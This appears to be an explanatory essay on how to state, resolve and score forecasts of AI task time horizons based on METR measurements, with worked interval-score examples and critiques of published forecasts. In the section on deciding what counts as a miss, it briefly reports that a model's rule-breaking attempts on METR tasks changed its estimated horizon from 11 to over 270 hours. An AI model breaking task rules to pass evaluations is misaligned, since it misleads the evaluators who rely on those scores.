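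A forecast should define "80% success". In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss separates success on a task of average difficulty for its length from average success on all tasks of that length. Average success is lower because very hard tasks reduce the average more than easy ones raise it. Under exponential growth, his model forecasts a one-month time horizon at 80% success in February 2029 by the first definition and October 2030 by the second.

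The forecast should also state the task length in hours, because "a month" can mean different numbers of hours. At this pace, the horizon takes another nine months to grow from 167 hours to the roughly 730 that Moss seems to count as a month.

The range must be a prediction interval for the date, not the slope's confidence interval converted into dates. In the example, combining METR's confidence interval for the slope with the error in the starting level gave a 10-month range. Including future shocks and breaks more than doubled it.

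The chance of a break is best stated in a separate sentence because it is a judgment, and readers may have good reasons to choose a different number. Someone who expects AI to keep speeding up AI research can then give more weight to the case where the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled in October 2026, the time horizon would be about 660,000 hours by April 2029, compared with 470 hours if it halved. A single range covering both cases would hide the disagreement over whether growth will speed up or slow down.

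The last sentence covers the gap between benchmarks and real work, which the number doesn't include. If benchmark time horizons stay 30 times as long as those on real work, AI will reach the same milestone at work about 21 months later. That delay is longer than the 18-month width of the 80% range, so leaving out the sentence could mislead readers at least as much as leaving out the range.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a miss

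Forecasters also need to decide how they will judge the outcome before they know it, because time-horizon measurements leave a lot of room for argument afterwards. METR warns that its results page is not a complete record of the most capable models, and lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a measurement. METR also takes at least one or two weeks to run an evaluation, and can publish the result much later.

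A suitable rule for the forecast above would count the milestone as reached when METR publishes a central estimate of at least 167 hours for a public model, using TH2 or its successor and counting rule-breaking attempts as failures. The date would be the model's release date. The treatment of rule-breaking alone can decide the result, since it moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to more than 270. The rule should also cover the possibility that METR stops publishing comparable estimates. The simplest choice is to cancel the forecast in that case, because a replacement measure chosen later could favour one side.

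A forecast of the time horizon on a fixed date is easier to score than a forecast of when the horizon will reach a given length. If progress stalls, the second kind may stay unresolved for years, and nobody can measure its error in the meantime. The fixed-date version of the updated forecast has a median of about 280 hours in November 2027, with an 80% range of 68 to 1,200 hours.

A published reading also has measurement error. If that error is as large as the error in the starting level and independent of it, the range has to be about 11% wider on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 58 to 1,400 hours. Any error the two readings share would cancel, so the correct widening is somewhere between zero and 11%.

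One result outside an 80% range does not discredit the method, because one in five should fall outside. If the ranges are right, ten independent forecasts should produce two misses on average, and the chance of five or more is about 3%. However, forecasts for successive years from the same starting point are not independent. If the starting level is too low, they will all tend to be too low.

### How scoring rewards an honest range

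Counting misses is not enough to judge a forecaster, who could avoid them by giving enormous ranges. A proper scoring rule solves this problem. Forecasters get their best expected score under such a rule by stating what they really believe. Nguyen and Fithian used rules of this kind to compare ways of estimating time horizons, and the Brier score does the same job for yes-or-no questions. For ranges, a common choice is the interval score:

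score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside the range

A lower score is better. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range, and α is the probability that the range leaves out. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance outside the range adds 2/α, or ten, points to the score. Time horizons are best scored on a logarithmic scale.

The rule rewards honest ranges because widening a range always adds to the score, but reduces the penalty only if the outcome falls outside the range. Suppose a forecaster raises the top of an 80% range by 0.01. This always adds 0.01 to the score, but subtracts 0.10 if the outcome is above the range. Raising the top is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such an outcome is more than one in ten. The same holds at the bottom, so the best range leaves exactly a 10% chance on each side.

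Consider a forecaster whose beliefs about the logarithm of a future time horizon follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Range stated | Factor either way | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the honest width | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Honest 80% range | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Twice the honest width | 13 | 5.2 |

For example, Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 had 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. This is a 60% range, so each unit of distance outside it adds five points to the score. The width is ln(40/15), or 0.98. If the final time horizon is 40 hours, the outcome is at the edge of the range and her score is 0.98. If it is 52 hours, she scores 2.29. A more cautious forecaster with a range from 10 to 60 hours would score 1.79 in both cases, worse than Cotra in the first and better in the second. It takes many outcomes to show which forecaster judges their own uncertainty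 better.

### How published forecasts state their uncertainty

METR gives an interval for each model's time horizon and a confidence interval for the slope, which together describe measurement error well. Its 2025 forecast dates do not account for possible changes in the trend. Its assessment of Anthropic gives a range for the speed-up but does not use it to forecast future time horizons. The assessment also lists the kinds of important evidence Anthropic redacted, which helps readers judge how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

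Moss gives an interval for each of several curves and leaves readers to decide how likely each curve is. His example is a reader who gives equal weight to two upward-bending curves. If we instead weight his exponential, quadratic and power-law curves equally, the 95% range for reaching a one-month time horizon runs from about spring 2027 to spring 2029. That is two years wide, compared with 14 months for the exponential alone. He leaves out the uncertainty in human completion times, and his smooth curves do not allow for a sudden break in the trend after the forecast is made.

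The AI Futures Project's model can produce many paths, including ones in which doublings speed up or slow down, a possibility that METR's interval omits. But some of the model's most important inputs are based on judgment, and changing one of them can move a milestone's forecast date by two decades. When the project graded *AI 2027*, the result also depended on which of the model's paths it used. A forecaster who wants credit for a range should publish it in a form that others can score, alongside any single path used to tell a story.

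*METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI) and calls a return to slower growth likely. Its summary gives no range for the median and no probability for "likely". One reader could take "likely" to mean a 55% chance of a slowdown and another a 90% chance, and no outcome would show which reading was correct.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), shows why such details matter. It finds that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check whether forecasters' probabilities are accurate, and that forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wordings of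 the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than as point estimates. That suits a government that has to prepare for several outcomes, and a three-year range of 280 to 230,000 hours supports their case. But scenarios without probabilities don't help planners decide how much to spend on each one, and nobody can score them afterwards.

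They also suggest agreeing on events that should make planners reconsider. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, which they think would call for revising the assumptions behind long timelines. Like a forecast, such a trigger needs a task suite, a success rate and a number of hours to be usable. If planners chose a 50% time horizon of 80 hours (two working weeks) on METR's tasks, the central forecast would reach it around the end of March 2027. A trigger that required the same success rate on a company's own projects might be met almost two years later.
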